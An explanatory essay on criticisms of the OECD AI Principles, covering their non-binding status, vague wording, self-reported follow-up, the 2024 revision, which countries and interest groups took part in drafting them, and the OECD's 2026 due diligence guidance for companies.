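# Criticisms of the OECD AI Principles and of the OECD's approach to AI policy

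## The OECD AI Principles and the committee behind them

The OECD AI Principles are ten short statements about how people should build and use artificial intelligence and what governments should do about it. Ministers from the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted them in Paris in May 2019. They were the first AI standard agreed between governments. They are the core of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which also contains definitions and instructions for follow-up. The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice, in November 2023 and May 2024.

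The OECD dates from 1961 and has 38 member countries, most of them rich. Its members include the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and most of the European Union, but not China or India. It cannot pass laws. Its staff collect data and write analysis, while officials from the member governments sit on committees where they compare policies and draft common standards. Drafts then go to the Council, the governing body, where every member has a seat and one vote. Under the OECD's founding convention, the Council acts by mutual agreement. If a member abstains, the others can still adopt the measure, but it does not apply to that member. A single vote against blocks the measure, so a committee that wants a text adopted has to find wording that no member government will vote against.

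### What a Recommendation commits a government to

The Council can act in several legal forms, and the differences between them matter for almost everything critics have said about the Principles. A Decision is legally binding on every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it. An international agreement, which governments negotiate within the OECD, binds the states that become parties to it. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD describes it as a "political commitment" and expects that governments "will do their best" to carry it out. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation, notes that most OECD instruments do not bind members.

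The OECD uses the term "Adherent" for any government that has signed up to a Recommendation, whether or not its country is an OECD member. Most Adherents signed up freely, but a country that wants to join the OECD has less choice, because the OECD makes acceptance of its existing legal instruments a condition of membership.

The OECD's Recommendation needed no ratification, unlike the nearest comparable treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a separate organisation in Strasbourg, concerned mainly with human rights and democracy. Its convention opened for signature in September 2024 and was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Once such a treaty is in force, the states that have ratified it are obliged to each other under international law to comply, but entry into force can take years. In *The role of the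 OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Karamanli (2026) was still urging governments to sign and ratify the convention so that it could enter into force.

A statute, by contrast, binds people and companies inside a country, and regulators and courts enforce it. Words from a Recommendation can gain that kind of force if a legislature copies them into law. The European Union, for example, adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system in its AI Act. A company that falls under the definition has duties because of the Act, and the OECD text alone would impose none.

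The Recommendation's verbs follow from its legal status. The Council "recommends" that Adherents promote and implement the Principles, "calls on" AI actors (the organisations and individuals who build, deploy or operate AI systems) to do the same according to their roles, and "invites" other governments to join. The Council instructs only the OECD's own committee.

### The ten principles

The first five principles concern the conduct of everyone with a part in AI, companies included:

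- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being:** AI should benefit people and the planet, and help to reduce inequality.
- **Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy:** AI actors should respect the rule of law and people's rights, and keep humans able to oversee their systems.
- **Transparency and explainability:** people should know when they are dealing with AI, and those whom it harms should be able to challenge its output.
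- **Robustness, security and safety:** systems should work properly under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and humans should be able to override, repair or retire them.
- **Accountability:** those who build and run a system should answer for how it works, keep its data and decisions traceable, and manage its risks.

The other five are recommendations to governments:

- **Research and development:** invest public money in trustworthy AI and encourage private investment.
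- **An AI ecosystem:** widen access to data, computing power and connectivity.
- **Governance and policy:** let developers test systems in controlled settings, adapt existing regulation, and make national rules compatible with one another.
- **Skills and jobs:** train people to use AI, and support workers whom it displaces.
- **International co-operation:** share knowledge, and develop common technical standards and comparable statistics.

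OECD documents use "the OECD AI Principles" for all ten, although many commentators have only the first five in mind.

All ten depend on what counts as an AI system. The current definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they continue to adapt after deployment. The word "infers" distinguishes AI from ordinary software, and "content" makes it clear that the definition includes chatbots and image generators.

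### Who does the work

The Digital Policy Committee, called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) in older documents, drafted the Recommendation and looks after it. Its members are government delegates. AI is only part of its work. Yoichi Iida, who chaired it in 2022, described its mandate in *Inside the OECD* as studying and measuring the digital transformation as a whole, and developing policies and standards that help countries benefit from it and limit its risks.

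An OECD evaluation covering 2009 to 2020 found that the committee's work was highly relevant to members and had a moderate direct impact on policy. Delegates based in national capitals, who would have to act on what the committee agrees, took less part in its meetings than they had in the three years before 2009. The evaluation is weak evidence about the Principles, because it covers the whole digital programme and they were barely a year old when the period ended, but it is relevant to judging the committee that was to promote them.

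Since March 2022 the committee has had a Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), also made up of government delegates, which prepares most of its AI work. A different group, the informal group of experts that scoped the Principles in 2018 and 2019, was also called AIGO.

The OECD's staff, known as the secretariat, support both bodies. The Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies Division, part of the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, is in charge of this work. It also runs the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website with data on AI and a database of national policies.

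In February 2020, the OECD set up an informal network of outside experts from government, business, universities and civil society. The expert community grew after the OECD joined forces in July 2024 with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which fifteen founding members had launched in 2020. It now has more than 500 specialists, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. They advise and contribute to reports, but only the Council can adopt or amend the Recommendation.

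### From expert group to revised text

The OECD began working on AI in 2016 with a forum on where the technology was heading, and held an international conference the following year. In May 2018 the committee agreed to convene experts to scope a set of principles. More than 50 people from governments, industry, civil society, trade unions, the technical community and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned their final paper into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Ministers adopted it on 22 May.

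At their Osaka summit in June 2019, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, welcomed G20 AI Principles drawn from the Recommendation. Welcoming those principles did not make a country an Adherent to the Recommendation.

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, prompted much of the later revision. The committee approved a new definition of an AI system on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. On 3 May 2024 ministers amended the Principles themselves, adding text on misinformation, misuse and the safe shutdown of systems that go wrong.

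Forty-two governments signed up at the start. AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) lists them as the 36 countries that were then OECD members, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica have since become members. The current total is harder to pin down than it should be:

- In December 2023 the OECD (2024) counted 46 Adherents, of which 38 were members and eight were not.
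- After the 2024 revision, the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* gave the figure as 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union.
- Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) placed it among ten non-members, which would make 48 in all.
- The OECD's overview of the Principles, which is undated, gives 47.

Forty-seven states and the European Union would fit all of these figures, if some of them include the EU and others leave it out.

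### How follow-up works

In 2019 the Council told the committee to monitor how governments were implementing the Recommendation and to report within five years. The committee published interim reports in 2021 and 2023, then reported in April 2024 that Adherents were implementing the Recommendation. The text as revised in 2024 calls for another report by May 2029 and at least every ten years after that. Ten years is a long interval for this subject, given that the first version of the Recommendation needed a new definition of "AI system", its central term, after four and a half years.

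Between reports, the main source of information is a survey that the OECD started in 2020. Twice a year the secretariat invites a national contact point in each participating country, normally someone in government, to report new AI policies on a form with fields for the type of policy, its budget and the groups it is for. The answers go into the Observatory's public database. In January 2024 it held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and Adherents and the EU had reported 850 of them. By mid-2026 the OECD (2026) put the total at more than 2,200, from over 88 jurisdictions and organisations.

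For the 2024 report, the committee also sent the working party's delegates a questionnaire about difficulties in implementing the Principles and whether the Principles were still relevant. Governments therefore supplied most of the evidence about whether they were keeping their own commitment, and their delegates then approved the report. This approach has some justification, since ministries know their own programmes better than OECD staff in Paris do. But an entry in the database shows only that a government has reported a policy. It doesn't show whether the policy changed how anyone builds or uses AI, or whether the government would have adopted it anyway.

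The OECD has since added an index that combines several measures of how far countries have put the Recommendation into practice. It is meant to help governments find their strengths and weaknesses. The OECD cautions that the index is neither a ranking of countries nor an absolute measure of implementation.

The Recommendation provides no sanctions for an Adherent that ignores one of the Principles, and no body to which another government or a citizen could bring a complaint. It also provides for no inspections to check what ministries or companies have reported. A government that lags behind risks some awkwardness in front of its peers at the next meeting, and perhaps an unflattering comparison in a report.

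The committee's second line of work is aimed at companies. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a voluntary reporting framework, a questionnaire in which organisations describe how they apply the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. The code is a set of eleven voluntary actions for developers of advanced AI that the G7 governments agreed in 2023. A revised version of the framework followed in May 2026, and the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* is the first in a series of analyses of organisations' submissions.

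### The four criticisms

Critics object that the Principles are not binding, so a government can sign them and change nothing. They also find the wording so general that governments and companies with very different practices can all claim to comply. Another complaint is that rich countries and organised business had too much say over rules that are supposed to serve everyone. The most recent criticism is that the reporting framework does not hold the companies building the most capable models to account, because they choose whether to report and, if they do, describe their own conduct.

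## Are the Principles too weak and too vague to constrain anyone?

Critics often treat two complaints about the Principles as one: that nobody has to comply with them, and that nobody could say what compliance would be. A text can have either fault without the other. Drivers' legal duty to take "reasonable care" is vaguely worded, but courts enforce it and have spent a long time working out what it means. The standard for A4 paper is voluntary, even though it is exact to the millimetre. The two faults also need different remedies, since governments could turn the Principles into a treaty without clarifying the wording, or make the wording exact and leave compliance voluntary.

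### Nobody has to comply

The complaint about legal force comes down to a short argument:

1. A government or company that ignores the Principles breaks no law and pays no penalty.
2. A commitment that costs nothing to break does not change what anyone does.
3. The Principles therefore constrain nobody.

The Principles are not legally binding, and the OECD does not dispute this. White & Case, a law firm that tracks AI regulation, notes that the AI principles of the OECD, the UN and the G7 "impose no legal obligations on businesses". K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a British research programme on development and diplomacy, similarly notes that non-binding agreements between governments have no built-in penalty for non-compliance.

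Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, offers the United States as an example. It signed up to the Principles in 2019, under Donald Trump, and signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, under Joe Biden. Rotenberg writes in slides for CAIDP that the present Trump administration has "effectively abandoned its commitments". If he is right, it did so without any penalty from the OECD. But the example also includes a treaty, which a government can decline to ratify, so a binding text would not automatically have constrained the United States.

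Rotenberg's charge also depends on what the United States had promised. Under one of the Principles, governments should adapt their regulation, "as appropriate", to encourage "innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". An administration that removes AI rules to help its industry can cite that line in its defence.

Premise 2 is much less secure. Governments keep some promises that nobody enforces, because they want other countries' rules to match their own, or because a ministry can use the promise to win an argument at home. K4DD also argues that having no penalty makes an agreement quicker to adopt, easier to adapt, and more attractive to join. The Principles' legal status therefore can't settle whether they have changed anyone's conduct, which requires evidence of what governments and companies have done.

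### Nobody can say what compliance is

The complaint about vagueness has different premises:

1. A standard constrains people only if someone can tell whether they have met it.
2. The wording of the Principles is so general, and so heavily qualified, that developers and governments with opposed practices can all claim to have met them.
3. The Principles therefore constrain nobody, and would not do so even as law unless a court or regulator supplied the missing detail.

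Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant and visiting professor who works on privacy, made an early version of this case four days after ministers adopted the Principles. Clarke (2019) checked the OECD's text against 50 principles he had already condensed from a large set of published AI guidelines. The text matched 20 of them, while guidelines published a month earlier by the European Commission's expert group matched 37. Clarke concluded that the weakness of the OECD's document would help companies and agencies that wanted to use AI "without due care".

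The score mostly measures coverage. A document could touch on all 50 of Clarke's points in very loose language, and the list of 50 is Clarke's own. Clarke's comments on particular phrases are more useful here. Clarke objected that an organisation that must only "commit to" transparency need not deliver it. The phrase "consistent with the state of art" excuses an organisation if the technology isn't good enough. The Principles also called for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", which means that a human must be able to review a decision but nobody has to do so, and even that capacity appears only as an example. All three phrases remain in the current text, except that "human determination" has become "human agency and oversight".

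### One clause and one release

The safety principle is a good test of this criticism because a vague rule could do the most damage in safety. Suppose a developer tests a model before release and finds that it can guide an untrained person through breaking into a company's computer network. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter to catch any it fails to refuse, and releases the model. Has the developer breached the principle?

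Under the OECD's current wording, AI systems should be safe in conditions of "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse" and should not pose "unreasonable" risks. Suppose a developer's own tests show that its model can find security holes in software, and that one harmful request in two hundred still gets through. The requirement to cover foreseeable misuse is fairly firm, because the developer can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen it. But the clause provides no threshold for unreasonable risk, no method for setting one, and no baseline to compare the risk with. The developer might point out that rival models can already do the same thing, or that security staff will use the capability to find holes before criminals do. The wording would equally allow a critic to compare the release with keeping the model back.

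The 2024 revision added a second clause, under which mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or decommission a system "as needed" if it risks causing "undue harm". A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download a copy and nobody can recall it. One could read the clause as a ban on releasing dangerous models in that way, which would be a serious constraint, or read "as appropriate" as an exemption for exactly those models. "Undue" has the same problem as "unreasonable", and the text does not assign anyone to decide when a shutdown is "needed".

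Under the accountability principle, the developer should manage risks throughout the system's life, according to its role, the context and its "ability to act". It could claim to have met this principle too, because it ran tests and built a filter.

Some conduct would fail on any sensible reading of the clause. A developer that found the capability and released the model with no safeguards and no way to withdraw it would struggle to defend itself. So premise 2 is too strong if it means that anything could pass. But the clause doesn't help with the harder decision of whether to withhold the model or release it behind a mediocre filter.

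Lawyers are used to words like "unreasonable". Under a statute, a regulator or court would eventually rule on a case like this one, and the ruling would guide the next developer. Nobody rules on cases under the Recommendation, so the word remains as open as when ministers adopted it, and the complaints about weakness and vagueness reinforce each other.

The OECD's defence is that it wanted a text "flexible enough to stand the test of time", with practical guidance to follow. This has some merit, since a numerical limit written to fit the models of 2019 might not have fitted later ones. But the defence depends on the guidance being specific. OECD Watch, a civil society network, complained in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the OECD's guidance for companies failed to identify AI's many human and environmental risks, though it still found the guidance useful.

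### The 2024 verdict

In its April 2024 implementation report, the OECD judged the Recommendation "fit for purpose overall". It relied on the 850 policies that Adherents and the European Union had reported to its database, and on the delegates' questionnaire. For principle after principle, it found that "evidence indicates progress by Adherents".

The delegates' answers were more mixed. Most reported good results from signing up and described the Principles as a solid base for national policy. But some had trouble putting them into practice, mainly in turning the values-based principles into practical measures, "given their high-level and wide-ranging nature". Several thought the Principles might not be enough to deal with AI's risks without regulation or other measures. One wanted more work on whether they were effective at all, particularly against the risks of the most advanced systems.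 The delegates' governments had chosen to sign the text or had accepted it as members, and had little reason to criticise it, so their answers support the charge of vagueness better than Clarke's score does.

It is unclear how widely Adherents shared any of these views, whether praise or complaints. There were 46 Adherents at the time, but the OECD based its chart of the opportunities in generative AI on 17 respondents and its chart of the risks on seven. It wrote that "most Adherents" saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks, which seven replies cannot establish. For most other questions, it used words such as "some" and "several".

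The count of 850 has a different weakness, which is that a policy can match a Principle without having been influenced by it. The OECD's examples for the transparency principle include a 2016 French law on algorithms used by government and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, a year before ministers adopted the Principles in May 2019. Governments also had other reasons to write AI policies in the years that followed, such as competition for investment and, from late 2022, public alarm and excitement about chatbots.

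Governments that had not signed up to the Principles offer a rough guide to what Adherents would have done without them. These governments reported the other 170 of the database's 1,020 initiatives, or about seven per jurisdiction, compared with about 18 per Adherent. But most Adherents are rich countries with more money for AI programmes and more officials to fill in the OECD's form, which could explain the gap even if the Principles had no effect.

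Direct borrowing is better evidence, and it is enough to show that the Principles have influenced official texts. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that their national AI strategies draw on the Principles, and Denmark and Ireland worked them into guidelines for the public sector. These are also the governments' own reports, but anyone can check them against the documents. On human rights and fairness, though, the OECD found that Adherents had issued "primarily non-binding guidelines", so in this area the voluntary Principles had mostly led to more voluntary guidance.

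### The case for flexibility

*Evolving with innovation*, a post by OECD writers on the organisation's website, replies directly to the complaint about legal force, though it does not officially represent the OECD's views. It argues that governments can adapt non-binding principles to their own circumstances "at a manageable pace". It also concedes that the Principles alone cannot produce trustworthy AI, and that much depends on how countries build them into national strategies and regulation. On this view, the constraints come from national laws, and the Principles help make those laws compatible, so that a company working in several countries faces rules that may differ but don't conflict.

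The best evidence that the OECD's work has influenced binding rules is its definition of an AI system, which the drafters of the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both adopted. There is little doubt that the OECD's definition led to the other two, since shared wording is unlikely to arise by accident. Companies benefit because they can work out once whether a product counts as AI and expect much the same answer under both texts.

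However, a definition settles only which systems a law covers, not what the law requires of them. The OECD's definition is also not one of the ten Principles, and it is much more exact than they are. Its success shows that the Recommendation has affected law, but it doesn't show that the safety principle, for example, has changed how any developer behaves.

A comparison by Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation, suggests that the Principles fit national rules loosely. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, matched 74 kinds of regulatory requirement to the five values-based principles. They left out the five recommendations to governments, which make up half of the text, as "less tangible". Because so many requirements fall under so few principles, two countries could each match the accountability principle without sharing a single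 requirement.

The 2024 revision showed that the share of requirements under each principle depends on how the OECD arranges its text. The OECD moved its text on risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, so Giardini and Fritz moved requirements on risk assessment, disclosure and monitoring with it. This raised the share of requirements under accountability by 8 percentage points, to 32 per cent, without any country having to change a law. In Canada and the United States the share rose by 16 points, because a larger part of their rules concerned risk.

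The comparison shows that a wide range of national rules can sit under the Principles, and that countries mix them differently. It is a poor measure of how strict those rules are, because it counts types of requirement without considering how demanding each one is. In its own 2024 report, the OECD also acknowledged "key differences in approach" among the laws that countries were writing. The EU and Canada had proposed AI laws that would apply across the economy, while the United Kingdom had issued principles for its existing regulators. All of them could claim to be implementing the same Recommendation. The OECD sees this as the advantage of a flexible text, but a critic who wants the Principles to rule something out would see it as the problem.

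### What the 2024 revision changed

When ministers revised the Principles in May 2024, they mostly widened the wording rather than tightening it. The new clause on overriding and decommissioning systems followed a November 2023 summit in the United Kingdom, where governments discussed the risk of humans losing control of AI. Safeguards must now also cover uses outside a system's intended purpose and misuse, whether deliberate or not. In response to generative AI, ministers added that people who build or run AI should address misinformation that it amplifies, and that mechanisms should protect the integrity of information. They also added environmental sustainability, responsible business conduct, and risks to labour and intellectual property rights.

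Many of these additions contain qualifiers that let adherents avoid them. The override clause includes "as appropriate" and "as needed", and the clause on information integrity applies "where technically feasible". Adherents had asked for more specific and actionable recommendations, but the revision added subjects at about the same level of generality. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), an index of national AI policies, goes further on shutdown by recommending a "Termination Obligation". The OECD's clause covers only the ability to shut a system down. Clarke had found the same gap between capacity and duty in the original text.

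Two smaller edits look like a retreat, and both concern people whom AI systems treat badly.

One change affects anyone who wants to contest a decision. If a bank refused a woman a loan because of an AI system's score, under the 2019 text it should have explained the factors and reasoning behind the refusal in "plain and easy-to-understand" terms, so that she could challenge it. Under the 2024 text, the bank should still provide information that enables her to challenge the output, but the wording no longer specifies that this information must be plain or cover the system's logic. The bank need give a plain explanation only "where feasible and useful", to help her understand the output. Giardini and Fritz write that the plain explanation moved from helping people understand an output to helping them challenge it, but a comparison of the two texts shows the reverse.

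She has lost something on paper, but less than it might seem, because the 2019 text already limited everything in this principle to what was "appropriate to the context", which gave the bank an excuse. The new wording extends the explanation to the sources of the data, which could help her if the bank had the wrong records. She could hardly challenge anything with information she can't understand. CAIDP's 2025 recommendations include the ability to contest adverse outcomes. Neither version of the Principles fully secures that ability, because neither requires anyone to hear the challenge.

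The other edit changed "bias" to "harmful bias" in the 2019 list of risks that developers and users of AI should manage. The OECD explained that it wanted to single out bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or that reinforces stereotypes. There is a technical case for this, because statisticians call any systematic skew a bias, and some skews are useful. For example, researchers sometimes deliberately over-represent patients with a rare disease so that a model can learn to recognise it.

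The revised wording lets a company admit to a bias and dispute the harm. An employer whose software marks down applicants from one region might say that nobody has shown any damage, whereas under the earlier wording the skew alone would have been a risk to manage. But non-discrimination remains in the principle on human rights, and the revision moved it to the front of the list of values there. In the recommendation on research, "harmful bias" replaced "inappropriate bias", which was no stricter. The revision slightly weakened the wording on bias and on contesting decisions, which was already loose.

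### The OECD.AI Index

Some Adherents had also asked the OECD for ways to monitor and report on progress, including benchmarking. The OECD.AI Index, which combines several measures of countries' progress, partly meets this request. According to the OECD's 2024 report, an expert group began work on it in September 2023 with the University of Oxford's Saïd Business School. The plan was to build it from material the Observatory already held, including the database of national policies and figures on topics such as research, investment, jobs and skills.

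An index of this kind can show a ministry that its country trails its neighbours in, say, training or computing power, which is useful for the five recommendations to governments. It is less useful for the five values-based principles, because figures on investment and skills measure how much AI activity a country has but give little indication of whether the systems in use there are safe or whether people can contest the systems' decisions. To the extent that the Index draws on the policy database, it also shares the weaknesses of the 850 initiatives.

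A national score also can't show whether a particular developer released a dangerous model. And because the OECD does not treat the Index as an absolute measure of implementation, no score on it is a finding that a government has broken its commitment. The Adherents that wanted benchmarking have a version of it, but critics are still without what some of them wanted, which was for someone to determine whether a government or a company has complied.

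## Who takes part: member countries, business and civil society

Critics who say that rich countries write the rules, or that business sets the agenda, may mean that these groups have a seat, that they have influence, or that they have captured the organisation. Each claim needs different evidence. A country or an interest group has a seat if it may attend and speak, which membership lists and rules of procedure can prove. It has influence if the text would have been different without it. Showing this takes successive drafts, or at least a record of what the group asked for and what it got. Capture is a stronger charge, that an organisation has come to serve one party at the expense of everyone else it is supposed to serve. Proving it would take a run of decisions in which the same party prevailed over objections, and some sign that governments gave way to that party rather than simply agreeing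 with it.

### Which countries are in

Seats are the easy part. Of the OECD's 38 members, 26 are European:

- Europe: Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom
- The Americas: Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and the United States
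- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, Japan, Korea and New Zealand
- Israel and Türkiye

According to the OECD, eight non-members had also signed up to the Recommendation by December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia followed in 2025. The nine include only one African country, Egypt, and do not include China, India or Russia.

Other AI initiatives have similar gaps. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts serving in a personal capacity, counted the parties to a sample of seven initiatives: the OECD AI Principles, the G20's version of them, a GPAI declaration, a G7 statement, the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United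 States were party to all seven, while 118 countries were party to none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

The count depends partly on the choice of sample. The G7 and G20 have restricted membership, and the advisory body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which came from organisations that nearly every state belongs to. The advisory body was also arguing for new UN institutions. But the count is a sound measure of how many countries are outside the smaller groups, and the number is higher for the Principles alone. They had 46 Adherents at the end of 2023, so 147 of the UN's 193 members had not signed.

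Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, object that the OECD's Principles and similar frameworks are "gaining momentum without the inclusion of most Global Majority countries", their term for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. Their account of the African Union's 2024 AI strategy gives some idea of what other drafters might have written. The strategy has a separate category for risks to African values, including the loss of native knowledge and cultural identity, and it covers electronic waste and the threat that data centres pose to water supplies. The Principles mention diversity and environmental sustainability only in more general terms.

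Yet Okolo and Raji also find that a Nigerian AI bill has no provisions on sustainability or inclusive growth, which are both in the OECD's text. Their evidence shows that most governments were not represented and suggests that some would have chosen a different emphasis. They give no example of the OECD refusing a change that an excluded government had requested.

### A say, or a chance to sign

The OECD usually replies that the Principles have spread well beyond its membership. The G20 has its own version, which Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, describe as also non-binding. This version is good evidence that governments outside the OECD, including China's and Russia's, could accept the ideas, but not that they helped draft them, because OECD ministers had already adopted the original.

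Any government can adhere to the Recommendation, and the OECD invites those that haven't to "take due account of, and adhere to" it. A government that adheres now accepts the text as it stands. It may have some part in later revisions, because members and partner countries of the Digital Policy Committee can both nominate delegates to the Working Party on AI Governance. But a non-member has no vote in the Council.

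None of the six non-members that signed the Principles on the first day in 2019 appears on the OECD's published list of the expert group that scoped them. The list does include three other non-members, Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but none of them signed that day. The six may still have been able to give their views in the committee.

The merger with GPAI offers newcomers more, because they can help decide what GPAI studies and publishes. The OECD says GPAI's members now take part "on equal footing". India, Senegal and Serbia, which were not among the Adherents of December 2023, are members, and India chaired GPAI at the time of the merger. Their delegates sit in the Plenary, which meets twice a year, approves the work programme, endorses policy papers and decides on new members.

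They cannot use GPAI to rewrite the Principles, which the OECD calls the "common foundation" of its work. A country that wants to join GPAI now must adhere to the Recommendation, show that it can nominate qualified experts, get the consent of every existing member and pay €20,000 a year. The fee is small for a government, but a poor country may find it harder to supply the experts. Signing the Principles does not automatically make a country a member. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine are Adherents but do not appear on GPAI's membership list.

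OECD staff describe a different kind of participation in *From dialogue to delivery* (2026). With support from Japan and the United Kingdom, the OECD held workshops in Bangkok in 2025 and 2026 where Southeast Asian officials helped to develop its AI Policy Toolkit, a resource for governments planning their own policies. Officials asked how they could adapt it to national conditions and use it to decide what to do first. The staff conclude that the challenge is "no longer defining principles but making them work in practice", but this is easier for the OECD to say because its own members defined the Principles.

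### The case for a small group

There is a reasonable argument for starting with few countries. Moisés Naím, a writer on international affairs, made it in general terms in his essay *Minilateralism* (2009), which proposed bringing together the smallest number of countries that can make the largest difference to a problem, then building wider agreements on what they settle. The OECD's timetable fits this argument well, since it went from convening experts to adopting the text in only a year. Because each member has a veto, every additional government with different views on privacy or state surveillance would have made agreement slower and probably the wording weaker.

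China and Russia, as G20 members, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's text within weeks, which complicates the argument. Either the disagreement was smaller than supposed or the wording was loose enough to hide it. Naím's test also counts against the OECD on risks from the most capable models, because China, whose companies are among the leading developers, is not a member. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence argued that talks between "non-likeminded countries" could help them prepare to co-operate on safety standards and in a crisis. The UN planned the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026, and in April the OECD submitted comments on the session's themes and structure.

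Having a small group write the first text was reasonable, but expecting everyone else to adopt that text unchanged is harder to justify. Seven years later, outsiders still have far more opportunities to sign or apply it than to amend it.

### What standing business has

Business has had an official place at the OECD since 1962, when national business federations set up the body now called Business at OECD, or BIAC. Business at OECD says in its *2024 Policy Group Profiles* (2024) that these federations represent more than 10 million companies. Its *2023 Policy Group Profiles* (2023) advertises membership as a way to gain access to OECD committees, working parties and expert groups, with opportunities at ministerial level.

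Other interests also have formal standing, and on paper business has no privilege over the unions. The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) represents organised labour, the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) represents civil society groups, and the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC) represents engineers and standards bodies. The OECD says that all three, like BIAC, nominate people to its expert network and take part in the Working Party on AI Governance. In GPAI's Plenary, business, unions and civil society are observers, who can speak but not decide.

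The 2019 expert group shows how the numbers worked out in practice. The OECD's list has 55 members. Sorting the invited experts by employer gives this breakdown:

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Governments and the European Commission | 33 |
| Companies (four through BIAC, five invited) | 9 |
| Universities and research institutes | 5 |
| Civil society (two through CSISAC, two invited) | 4 |
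| Trade unions | 2 |
| Technical community | 1 |
| UNESCO | 1 |

One of the nine company members also led a research institute, so the business count could be eight. Either way, governments had a clear majority, and companies outnumbered unions and civil society combined. IBM and Microsoft took part through BIAC. Experts from DeepMind and OpenAI were invited, so two of the developers that the Principles would cover helped to scope them. But Marc Rotenberg, who now criticizes how governments have kept to the Principles, represented CSISAC in the same group.

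Some business representatives have also stayed involved for a long time. According to the OECD's profile of Barry O'Brien, an IBM executive, he belonged to the 2019 group, co-chaired an OECD working group on trustworthy AI for two years, chairs BIAC's AI group and was its nominee for GPAI's Steering Group in 2025. Someone with that record knows the officials and the history of each phrase, which could plausibly give him influence, but the record doesn't show whether he changed any of the wording.

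The overlap between what business asks for and what the OECD adopts is only weak evidence of business influence. In its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025), Business at OECD welcomed disclosure "on a voluntary basis at the discretion of individual organizations" and asked for compatible rules across borders. The Recommendation contains much that business would like, including support for policy that "preserves economic incentives to innovate", flexible regulation and compatible national rules. But the statement came almost a year after the 2024 revision, so it cannot have caused any of this, and governments that want investment have their own reasons to write such clauses. The OECD was also founded for economic co-operation, so it has reason to care about growth even if business has not captured it.

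The Recommendation also addresses concerns of labour and civil society. It refers to "internationally recognised labour rights", calls for "social dialogue" over job losses, and covers discrimination, privacy and the ability to challenge an AI system's output. Business's main request, however, was about the form of the rules, and their voluntary form limits what all of these clauses can achieve.

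### The 2026 due diligence guidance

The OECD's guidance for companies is a better test, because unions and campaigners have published what they wanted and what they think is missing. The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) explains how companies should look for and deal with harm connected with their AI activities. It draws on the work of an expert group of more than 100 people from governments, companies, unions and civil society. BIAC, TUAC, CSISAC and OECD Watch commented on it, and the Digital Policy Committee and the Investment Committee approved it in January 2026.

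The OECD addresses three kinds of company: suppliers of inputs such as data, computing power and finance; developers and operators of AI systems; and businesses that use AI, such as banks and manufacturers. It asks all of them to take six steps:

1. Build responsible conduct into company policy and management.
2. Identify actual and possible harms.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce them.
4. Track the results.
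5. Report what they have done.
6. Provide a remedy, or help to provide one, where appropriate.

These steps come from the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, voluntary standards from 1976 that governments last updated in 2023. Those guidelines have a complaints process, which the Recommendation on AI lacks. Suppose a contractor in Manila pays people to label violent images for a developer based in an OECD country, and offers them no psychological support. The workers' union could take a case to the developer's National Contact Point, an office in its home country that promotes the guidelines and handles complaints about companies. Any person or organisation may file a complaint, which can concern a company's operations anywhere in the world.

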